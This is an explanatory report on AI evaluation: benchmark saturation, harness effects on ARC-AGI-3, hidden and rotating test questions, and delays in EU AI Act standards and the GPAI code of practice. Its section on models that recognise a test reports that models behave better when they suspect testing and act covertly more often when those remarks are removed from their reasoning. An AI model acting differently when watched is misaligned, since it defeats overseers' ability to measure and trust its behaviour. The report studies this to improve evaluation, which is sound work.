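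Models can also outgrow a test without having seen any of it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation, describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of them, meaning that the best models' scores were too close for the differences to mean much. This was true of 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, so a new test has only a modest advantage.

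Saturation is good news when a test sets a minimum level of protection, because every model now meets it, as when nearly all cars earned a good rating in the small overlap crash test. Saturation is more serious when evaluators use a test to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. Once models pass such a test, it no longer provides reassurance, and evaluators need a harder one to find out how far the models' abilities exceed the dangerous level.

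### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, first had about 500 members of the public play the games. It scores models by how few moves they need compared with those players. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

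When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.51%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the record to 7.78%.

That low score puzzled OpenAI, whose model had already solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the test harness. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long history instead of cutting it. The same model's score on the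 public practice games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happens. They reached about 99% on the public games with two Claude models. They got part of that score by using the stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

ARC Prize then began to report two scores for each model. In September, it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in which the new model scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on a "provider adapter" with the two features that OpenAI had switched on. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026), but it needed the adapter to do so (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard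 harness, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| July (public games) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Between September and November, the score rose by 7.6 points on the standard harness and by 0.1 on the adapted one. The games therefore still separate a model from its successor under the standard harness, but are no longer a useful test under the adapted one. A safety rule for models scoring above 80% would cover GPT-6.2 Astra or exempt it depending on the harness, so locking only the questions doesn't settle whether the rule applies.

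The lock also has to cover the model's reasoning effort setting. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal conditions. It adds the adapter to show what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Attackers can use those features too, so the result with the adapter is usually more relevant for dangerous capabilities. But harnesses improve, so an evaluator that locks today's best harness will understate the danger a year later.

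An evaluator can replace the harness and then retest older models. Epoch AI did this for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It upgraded its software and raised the limits on how much text a model could process, and scores rose significantly. It retested the most important models and removed the old harness's results from its default chart. It called the new harness version 2.0.0 and has since published three smaller revisions, up to 2.0.3, that it does not expect to change existing scores. Readers can use the version number to tell which results are comparable.

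Nobody knows how much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from developers preparing specifically for the test. According to a Hacker News comment, the test's creator predicted saturation in about a year, "though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". Saturation took about half that time. The older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles give better evidence of real progress. Faisal reports that the winning score on a private set of them in ARC Prize's yearly competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because entries run offline and the puzzles stay with the organisers. Contestants could still train on published puzzles of the same kind, though, and any resulting improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

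### Models that recognise a test

In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the cars' software detected the official test from signs such as steering wheel position and speed, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, suggest that Volkswagen could not have written such precise software without detailed knowledge of the test procedure. Engineers had to build this detection into the cars, whereas an AI model can develop evaluation awareness as a side effect of getting better at reasoning about its situation.

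Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that several recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have written in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Models can behave better when they make such remarks. In an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, a model acted covertly more often when the researchers removed these remarks from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted some. Anthropic has also found internal signs of evaluation awareness in models that wrote nothing about it, so reading a model's reasoning does not reveal every case. Apollo Research tests models for deception and wants companies to give evaluators more access, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but much of its evidence comes from the companies' own reports.

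Evaluation awareness undermines comparisons between models even when the questions and harness stay the same. If each new model recognises an old test more often than the last one, scores improve while behaviour in ordinary use does not change.

### Hidden, rotating and retired questions

The usual remedy for leaks is to publish some questions for practice and hold back the rest. ARC Prize publishes one set of tasks, keeps a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models, and reserves a fully private set for competition entries that it can run itself. It reports record scores only on the two hidden sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

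Developers can use the practice set to check that their model works with the harness and to complain about unclear instructions before a result counts. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the hidden ones may also have trained on the public ones, but this comparison only works if the two sets are equally hard. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same harness, and those scores alone can't show whether it had trained on the public games or those games were easier.

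AILuminate applies the idea to safety. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released version 1.0 in December 2024 with about 12,000 practice prompts and as many hidden ones, covering 12 kinds of hazard such as violent crime and self-harm. Version 1.1 added French. Developers know the hazards and can test their models on the practice prompts, but the official grade depends on the hidden ones.

Chinese guidance puts more weight on the size and freshness of the question bank. Under TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, companies that offer generative AI to the public should keep at least 2,000 questions for testing their models' output. The questions should cover all 31 risks on the committee's list, and the company should update them at least once a month. It should also keep 500 questions that the model ought to refuse and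 500 that it ought to answer, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since November 2025, now covers the same subject. Monthly updates keep the questions topical but do little to stop a company from preparing its model for them, because the company that trains the model also keeps the bank.

Hidden questions also lose their value, because each test exposes them to the company whose model is answering. An evaluator can slow this down by rotating them. Suppose it has written 600 hidden questions and uses 200 in the first round. Each later round drops the 100 oldest and adds 100 that no company has seen. The supply lasts for five rounds, and each round after the first shares half its questions with the one before, which lets the evaluator compare the two. Using 200 new questions every time would protect better against leaks, but the supply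 would run out after three rounds and no two rounds would have a question in common.

Evaluators need to remove leaked questions immediately, so they need a way to detect leaks. They can ask models to complete a question from its first few words, much as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. They can also put a unique string of characters in every question file so that developers can keep those files out of training data, but this works only if developers look for the string. OpenAI also recommends password protection. For new tests, it favours tasks that experts write privately, although this costs far more than collecting tasks from the internet.

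Keeping a test secret doesn't fix it if it measures the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. The companies invested in whatever seemed to raise their scores, and the researchers measured how far each benchmark score exceeded the satisfaction of the customers it should have mattered to most. When both the questions and the weight given to each skill were kept private, this gap shrank on most benchmarks but widened on a few, depending on whether the hidden weights shifted credit towards skills that customers needed. The researchers treat their simulation as a source of hypotheses, since they set the customers' needs and the scoring rules by hand. For safety evaluators, the results suggest checking hidden questions against real incidents as well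 as keeping them secret.

### A safety test that updates itself

Writing new questions by hand is slow. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) automated most of the work for a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Its predecessor, AIR-BENCH 2024, sorted such requests into 314 kinds of risk taken from government and company policies, and neither the list nor the requests had changed since.

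The new system searches 16 government and policy sources for passages about AI and keeps those that describe a testable harm. An AI model then matches each passage to an existing risk or proposes a new one. People review the passages and the proposals. The first run added 21 risks, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), autonomous cyberattacks and faked media in elections. These risks came from 31 passages, 17 of them American and six Chinese.

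For each risk, one AI model drafts eight requests in the style of randomly chosen invented people, which makes the requests sound more natural. A larger model then criticises them until they are clear and realistic. A person can choose the best five, or the system can take the first five automatically. The system then produces versions in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. It also rewrote all the requests for the 314 old risks.

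A live test of this kind gives companies less notice than a fixed one. Ten of the 31 passages came from a risk management document by the US standards agency NIST, and some of the others came from international commitments. A developer could therefore lose points over a harm that no law yet requires it to prevent. An evaluator could avoid this by publishing the list of new risks some months before they count toward scores, while keeping the requests private.

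The researchers ran 14 models on the old and new English requests. A refusal earned 1 point, a partial or evasive answer 0.5, and full compliance 0. On average the models scored 0.06 lower on the new requests, but the change varied widely between models. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and from fourth place to ninth. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.61 to 0.64.

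Naphade and colleagues write that the largest drops occurred among the models that complied most readily. This doesn't fit their table well, because Kimi K2 had been one of the safer models on the old requests, and Mistral Large, by far the most compliant, fell by only 0.10. The old requests had been public since July 2024, so some developers may have trained their models to refuse them or others in the same style. The models may also have had more trouble with natural language than with the old requests' stilted wording. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

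GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both sets because a filter on each company's servers blocked every request before the model could read it. The scores therefore describe the service that customers use and don't show how the models would behave if someone got past the filter. The researchers did not measure how many harmless requests the filters would block.

### Comparing scores across versions

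When an evaluator changes the questions, it needs to know how much harder or easier the new ones are. It can find out by giving both sets to reference models that have not changed between tests. Suppose it tests a developer's model on the old questions in March and the model's successor on the new ones in September. The scores are percentages of safe answers.

| | Old questions | New questions | Change |
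|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models, average | 74 | 68 | −6 |
| Developer's model | 80 | 70 | −10 |

The reference models are the same in both columns, so their 6-point fall comes from the harder questions. The developer's model fell by 10 points, and the remaining 4 are its own:

own change = (70 − 80) − (68 − 74) = −4

Without the correction, the regulator might accuse the developer of a 10-point decline, or the developer might blame the whole decline on the test.

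Memorised questions make this calculation wrong, and the direction of the error depends on which models memorised them. Suppose the reference models had seen some of the old questions in training, which added 5 points to their old score. Without those points they would have scored 69, so the new questions are only 1 point harder. The developer's model has therefore declined by 9 points, and the correction hides more than half of that decline.

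Suppose instead that the developer's March model had memorised old questions worth 4 points, and the reference models had not. Without those points, it would have scored 76 in March instead of 80. The harder questions account for the whole fall from 76 to 70, so the new model is as safe as the old one, and the apparent 4-point decline comes from losing the benefit of memorisation. If the reference models had gained equally from memorised questions, the two errors would cancel out, but an evaluator can't count on that.

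The best reference models are therefore ones whose developers finished training them before the old requests were published. Among the 14 models that Naphade and colleagues tested, Llama 3 8B is a good candidate, because Meta released it in April 2024 and the AIR-BENCH 2024 paper came out that July. Its score fell by 0.09 on the new requests, and memorisation of the published ones can't explain that fall. Kimi K2's score fell by 0.19, about 0.10 more. The same Kimi K2 was tested on both sets, so the extra 0.10 must come from a difference in how it responds to them, possibly because it was trained on the old requests. However, a single small model is an unreliable reference, and an evaluator would want several.

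Reference models also need scores that can rise or fall. If evaluators had used only the two models that scored 1.00 on both sets, the new requests would have seemed no harder. Old models have the opposite problem on capability tests, where they may fail nearly everything on both versions. A company can change or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, so evaluators do better with models whose weights they can download and keep. Ulurmak and Kurban call for long-running comparisons of this kind with locked versions.

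Everything else has to stay the same as well. Many safety tests use an AI model to judge the answers, and a stricter judge would lower scores just as harder questions do, so Naphade and colleagues marked both sets with the same judge. As part of its grading, AILuminate compares a system's share of unsafe answers with those of reference models.

Chance limits what these results can show. With 100 questions and a score near 70%, the chance selection of questions typically moves the result by about 5 points, more than the 4 points in the example. With 1,000 questions, it moves the result by about 1.5 points. Of 445 articles about benchmarks in a review that Ulurmak and Kurban cite, only 16% used estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests when they compared results.

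Reference models can't correct for evaluation awareness either. If the tested model recognises that it is being tested and the older reference models don't, its score on the new test will look like a real improvement.

### Keeping both the model and the questions private

Hidden questions stay hidden only if the developer can't read them during the test. But most outside evaluators send their questions to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Some companies offer not to keep such data, but an evaluator has no sure way to check that they don't. For this reason, ARC Prize tests commercial models only on its semi-private set and accepts some risk that the questions will leak.

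The developer also has secrets to protect. A competitor that obtained the model's weights would have the whole product, and details of the training methods or safeguards would help rivals and attackers. Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem", which arises when each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. The evaluator may need to examine the model's internal workings, or to test a version without safeguards to see the worst it can do. The developer wants to be sure that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits and protects what it learns. The simplest way to be sure is to watch the evaluation, but this would reveal the test questions to the developer.

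Evaluation awareness makes the conflict worse. Apollo Research argues that evaluators now need access to the model's full reasoning, its internal activity, and any in-house tools the developer uses to make a model less aware that it is being tested. It suggests that evaluators could work in isolated, protected facilities. This would protect the developer's secrets, but if the developer ran the facilities, the evaluator's questions would be as exposed as before.

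A developer could submit one version of a model for testing and release another without the evaluator noticing, but this part of the problem looks easier to solve. Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each version an arbitrary identification code, which would let anyone check that the tested model is the released one without revealing how the model works. Any requirement tied to a particular version of a model needs something like this.

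They consider three remedies for the rest. A neutral third party could see both the model and the questions and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the third party. Cryptography might let an evaluator prove facts about a model without seeing it, but existing work protects the model and assumes its owner can see the whole test. Secure areas on computer chips could run the model and the questions together without showing either side the other's data. But in an early demonstration, the evaluator could still see the model's architecture, and the method worked only for simple benchmarks.

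ARC Prize's competition avoids the problem because entrants submit a complete system, which the organisers run offline. Evaluators can do the same with any model whose weights are public, but the companies with the most capable models keep their weights secret.

There are also good reasons not to hide the questions from the developer. After the group now known as METR tested one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Outsiders may also want to see the questions to judge whether the evaluator did its job properly. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an official body could accredit evaluators, and that developers could help by giving them more information about the model instead of looking at the test. They accept that evaluators would then sometimes have to rediscover what the developer already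 knew, but consider independence worth the extra work.

Evaluators have little power to insist on any of this. Bucknall and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that outside testing rested on voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked an evaluator's conditions could refuse the testing. A legal duty to allow outside tests would strengthen the evaluators' position, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written one could put the models' security at risk.

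## European harmonised standards and the moving deadline

Companies can read every requirement in a harmonised standard before they build a product, which gives them certainty they don't get from hidden tests. But most of the harmonised standards for AI are well over a year late, which is partly why the EU decided in 2026 to postpone its rules for high-risk systems.

### How a standard takes legal effect

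For AI, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies made up of national standards organisations. They had set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, and its experts write the drafts. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, that seven officials followed the committee. They explained the law to the drafters and pointed out problems early, but wrote none of the text. Each draft goes through a public enquiry, in which outsiders can read it and comment.

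The Commission checks a standard's final text against the law and the original request before citing it in the Official Journal. Until it is cited, a company that fully follows the published standard may still have to prove its compliance with the law some other way.

Even a cited standard may cover only part of what the law requires. If the maker of a recruitment tool follows a cited standard on quality management, authorities must presume that the maker's quality management complies, but the maker still has to show that the tool is accurate and its training data are sound.

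The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests and clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. These requirements suit a document that companies use to check their own products, but a company can also rehearse any test it can reproduce. A standard could describe how to write fresh questions instead of listing fixed ones, although two testers might then score the same model differently.

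The European Parliament or a member state can object that a cited standard does not fully meet the legal requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Dated editions

The year in the full name of the first AI standard, EN 18286:2026, matters legally because the Commission cites a particular edition. That edition keeps its legal effect even if CEN and CENELEC publish a better one. The new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and cited it too. The Commission can then set a later date for withdrawing the old edition, so that both give the presumption until then.

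Suppose CEN and CENELEC publish a new edition in March 2029. The Commission cites it in September 2029 and decides to withdraw the 2026 edition in March 2031. Until September 2029, only the 2026 edition gives a presumption of conformity, even though the new one has been out for six months. For the next 18 months, companies can choose between the two. After March 2031, a company may still build a new system to the old edition, but it must show by other means that the system complies. The citation works as a version lock, March 2031 is the sunset date, and the 18 months of overlap are the advance notice.

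The Commission has made many such updates for medical devices. *Updated EU harmonised standards under MDR*, by the certification company DQS, describes a Commission decision that added new and amended references for subjects such as the biological evaluation of devices and the symbols on their labels. The decision took effect on 17 June 2026, the day the Commission published it. Adding a reference without notice does manufacturers no harm, because they don't have to use it, but they need notice when the Commission withdraws a reference they rely on.

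A law could instead require companies to follow a standard "as amended", meaning whichever edition is current. The requirement would then keep up with the technology without further legislation. But a revision would change companies' legal duties on the day a private committee published it, without prior review by a public authority, and companies would get only as much notice as the committee chose to give. US federal rules on incorporating outside publications avoid this much as the EU does. They exclude revisions made after the approved edition until the agency acts again.

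Dated citations can fall behind new research. If researchers discover a new way to attack recruitment tools in 2027, a company that follows a 2026 edition keeps its presumption of conformity until someone changes the citation. The formal objection exists for such cases, but someone has to notice the problem and raise it, and the process takes time.

A standard's requirements can also change after its version is locked. Standards often refer to other standards, and by the usual drafting convention a reference without a year means the latest edition. If a cited standard requires a security test "in accordance with" another document and gives no year, the test changes when that document changes, even though the cited standard keeps the same name and date.

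### Almost three and a half years to the first standard

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, according to its later *Standardisation request*. The deadline was April 2025. If CEN and CENELEC had met it and the Commission had cited the standards immediately, companies would have had 16 months to apply them before most of the high-risk rules started in August 2026.

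In February 2025, two months before the deadline, Commission staff reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In June the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also missed, according to the European Parliament.

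The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, as a basis for the Act's quality management duty, although using an existing standard would have been quicker. It did so because the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in what they meant by "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. Companies that had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 hoping to be ready early therefore still had more to do.

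In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional decision to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the new target. To meet it, they asked JTC 21 to let a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments. ETUC, the European trade union confederation that leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) that the work had accelerated significantly by February 2026.

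The quality management standard was the first to be approved. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), went out for enquiry in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month. It had no legal effect yet, because its citation was expected later in 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

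The Commission has since cited the quality management standard. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The European Parliament's timeline gives October as the month of publication, which matches the date of the citation, not of the standard. All the other standards in the request were still in development that month.

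| Date | Standards | High-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests them by April 2025 | Still a proposal |
| August 2024 | Drafting continues | AI Act enters into force; most high-risk rules due in August 2026 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline | |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline | |
| November 2025 | Quality management draft in enquiry | Commission proposes a postponement |
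| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 | Postponement adopted on 8 July, in force on 27 July |
| October 2026 | Commission cites EN 18286 | |
| 2 December 2027 | | Start for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | | Start for regulated products, such as medical devices |

A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for designing, testing, documenting and correcting its products. The standard applies to AI providers in every sector, but it governs how they work, so a developer still lacks a cited standard for deciding, for example, how to measure the accuracy of a recruitment tool.

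The path of EN 18286 also gives a rough idea of how tight the new schedule is. It took about a year from enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft has to enter enquiry by early December 2026 for the Commission to cite the standard by 2 December 2027, the day the rules start. To give companies six months with the finished text before then, the draft would have had to enter enquiry by June 2026. One standard is weak evidence for a forecast. Later ones may go faster now that the drafters know what the Commission will accept, or more slowly, since people probably agree more easily on office procedures than on how to measure bias.

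### A start date that waits for the standards

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk rules only after it had confirmed that harmonised standards or other adequate tools for complying were available. The rules would apply six months after that confirmation to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 12 months after it to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. If the confirmation came late or not at all, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products.

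Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the condition and kept the final dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), and Parliament and the Council's joint act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), is dated 8 July. The table shows when the rules would have started under the proposal, depending on when the Commission confirmed that the tools were ready.

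| Commission confirms | Listed uses start | Regulated products start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 1 June 2028 |
| 1 October 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Fixed dates, as adopted | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the proposal, the rules could have applied earlier than the dates legislators adopted, but not later. The proposal also didn't guarantee six months' notice, because the final date overrode the six-month interval. If confirmation had come on 1 October 2027, makers of recruitment tools would have had two months with the standards. For companies, the two versions differ only if the standards are early, in which case the fixed dates give them extra time and job applicants and patients wait longer for protection.

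Companies gained a date they could plan around. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* had objected that the proposal left businesses with a "moving target", since the Commission could choose when to start the countdown to the deadline. The "adequate tools" test could also have meant a full set of standards or a few guidelines, and companies would have had to guess which the Commission would accept.

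Business groups disagreed about when the rules should start to apply. The European Parliament's March 2026 briefing reports that SME United, the small-business association, wanted the start tied to the availability of standards and official guidance. The technology industry association CCIA Europe asked for the fixed dates that legislators later adopted. Two telecommunications associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted a full year after the standards were in place. Small firms may have no affordable way to comply without a standard, so a fixed date is of little use to them until one exists. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to interpret the law before then, so it may care more about the date.

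Starting the rules a fixed time after the standards were finished, with no final date, would have given small firms what they needed. But many of the experts who write the standards work for companies that the rules will bind, and those companies would benefit from slow drafting if the law could not start until the standards were finished. A final date removes that incentive, though it could bring the rules into force before the standards are ready.

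The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. The estimate covers administrative costs, so it can't show whether the savings outweigh the harm that unregulated systems may do in the extra time. The consumer organisation BEUC was among those that objected to the delay.

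### What the delay bought

The postponement delayed the rules for listed uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that they only gave Brussels more time. She thinks the real problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date does not change. Someone who considers the demands reasonable could still share part of her criticism, because a delay helps only if the missing standards appear in the meantime.

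The amending regulation postponed the deadline, but it also simplified quality management for small firms and called for guidance to reduce overlap with product law. The first standard arrived within three months of the postponement, leaving companies more than 13 months to apply it. The core requirements on matters such as data and accuracy remain, however, and companies still have no cited standards for them.

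The lateness of the delay may do more lasting damage than its length. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started. Companies that had spent two years preparing for August 2026 had paid for work they could have put off, while those that had ignored the date lost nothing. The delay also means that the Act exempts more existing systems, as long as their design stays the same.

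An invented example shows how this can affect the next deadline. A company can prepare now for €400,000 by interpreting the law itself, and will then spend €150,000 on corrections when the standards appear. If it waits for the standards and the deadline holds, it has to rush the work at a cost of €600,000. If legislators postpone the rules again, it can do the work without hurry for €400,000. With p as the probability of another postponement, the expected costs in thousands of euros are:

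prepare now = 400 + 150 = 550

wait = 600 × (1 − p) + 400 × p = 600 − 200p

Waiting is cheaper if p, the chance of another postponement, is greater than one in four. The deadline has already been postponed once, six days before it was due, so a company could reasonably put p that high. If many companies wait, few will be ready when the new date approaches, which gives legislators a reason to postpone again.

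Once a standard is finished, preparing now no longer includes the €150,000 for corrections, so it costs €400,000, and waiting can never cost less than that. Companies have been roughly in this position on quality management since October 2026. Publishing the remaining standards promptly may therefore do more to get companies ready than repeating that the dates are final.

### If the standards don't arrive

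Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical requirements, called "common specifications", by legal act. It can do so if, for instance, the standards organisations miss their deadline or deliver something that does not satisfy the request. Following the specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it repeals the specifications that the standard replaces.

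Both deadlines had passed by the autumn of 2025, but in February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning common specifications at that stage. It valued the consensus among industry and society that goes into standards, and said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its review. If the Commission rejected a standard in the summer of 2027, it would have only a few months to write a substitute before the December start, and companies would have even less time to apply it.

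Guidance is quicker to write, and it tells companies how the Commission reads the law, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

According to the preamble to the amending regulation, the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time", but the start dates do not depend on this. Some of the promised documents will come late. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law, a year before the rules for those products start. It has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on monitoring systems after they go on sale, including a voluntary template, three months before the rules for listed uses apply.

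Makers of regulated products may have to wait longest for their standards. Legislators want the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act with the rules for each kind of product. These should build on AI standards the Commission has already cited, so they are unlikely to be finished before the general standards. The Act's requirements for these products start to apply in August 2028.

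The duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing. Companies would then have to interpret the duties themselves, and authorities in different countries may interpret them differently. Legislators gave that risk as a reason to have standards and guidance ready in time. It is also a reason to write common specifications for the most delayed subjects now, even if the Commission later replaces them. Some companies would have to adapt twice, but they would have a definite specification to follow.

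### Who can see the drafts

Companies with experts in JTC 21 learn what a standard is likely to require long before it is published. Under CEN and CENELEC's internal rules, working documents should not go to anyone outside the participating bodies. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the process lacked openness and that a few large companies dominated it. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents.

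Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice gave the complaint some support. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that an overriding public interest justified giving the public access to them. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect before it is cited, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to drafts and minutes.

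The Commission also denied that industry dominated the committee. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't easily check this because the Commission has no official statistics and the committee's list of members omits their professional affiliations. Even an accurate head count wouldn't show whether industry dominated, since a company that pays someone to work on standards full time can have more influence than several volunteers.

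Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that measures so important to carrying out EU law need transparent procedures, and she suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. The title of her announcement two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasised the request for more openness.

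The secrecy of early drafts probably limits the influence of companies outside the committee more than it limits their advance notice. The quality management draft went to enquiry a year before its citation and more than two years before the rules start, so anyone who followed the process knew roughly what to expect. But by then the committee had made most of the choices. The October 2025 decision to let a small group finish six delayed drafts could make this worse, because even many of JTC 21's own experts would see those texts only when they were nearly complete.

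## The EU code of practice and duties tied to the state of the art

Companies that make general-purpose AI models got their final written guidance, the code of practice, 23 days before the duties for new models began, though they had been able to read a near-final draft since March 2025. The legal publisher LexisNexis gave 2 May as the planned date for the final code. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*, the code came out on 10 July, the Commission and the AI Board (made up of member states) endorsed it on 1 August, and the duties started the next day.

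Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter's lead drafters assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies.

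### A fixed text with moving demands

The chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to use "state-of-the-art" methods to evaluate models, estimate risks and write their safety frameworks. It names no required test and sets no pass mark. The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at a given time.

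A developer that tests its model the same way its competitors do may therefore still fail to meet the requirement. If a university lab publishes a much better way to measure hacking ability, the requirement can become stricter even if the code's text stays the same. A developer may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

The code's changing standard comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires evaluation with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" (quoted from the Future of Life Institute's copy of the article). A code that prescribed one fixed test would have stopped matching the law as soon as better tests appeared.

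The glossary doesn't specify who decides what counts as the forefront, and in practice the developer decides first. The developer must keep a record of why it chose a particular method, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for that record and disagree.

### Updating the framework

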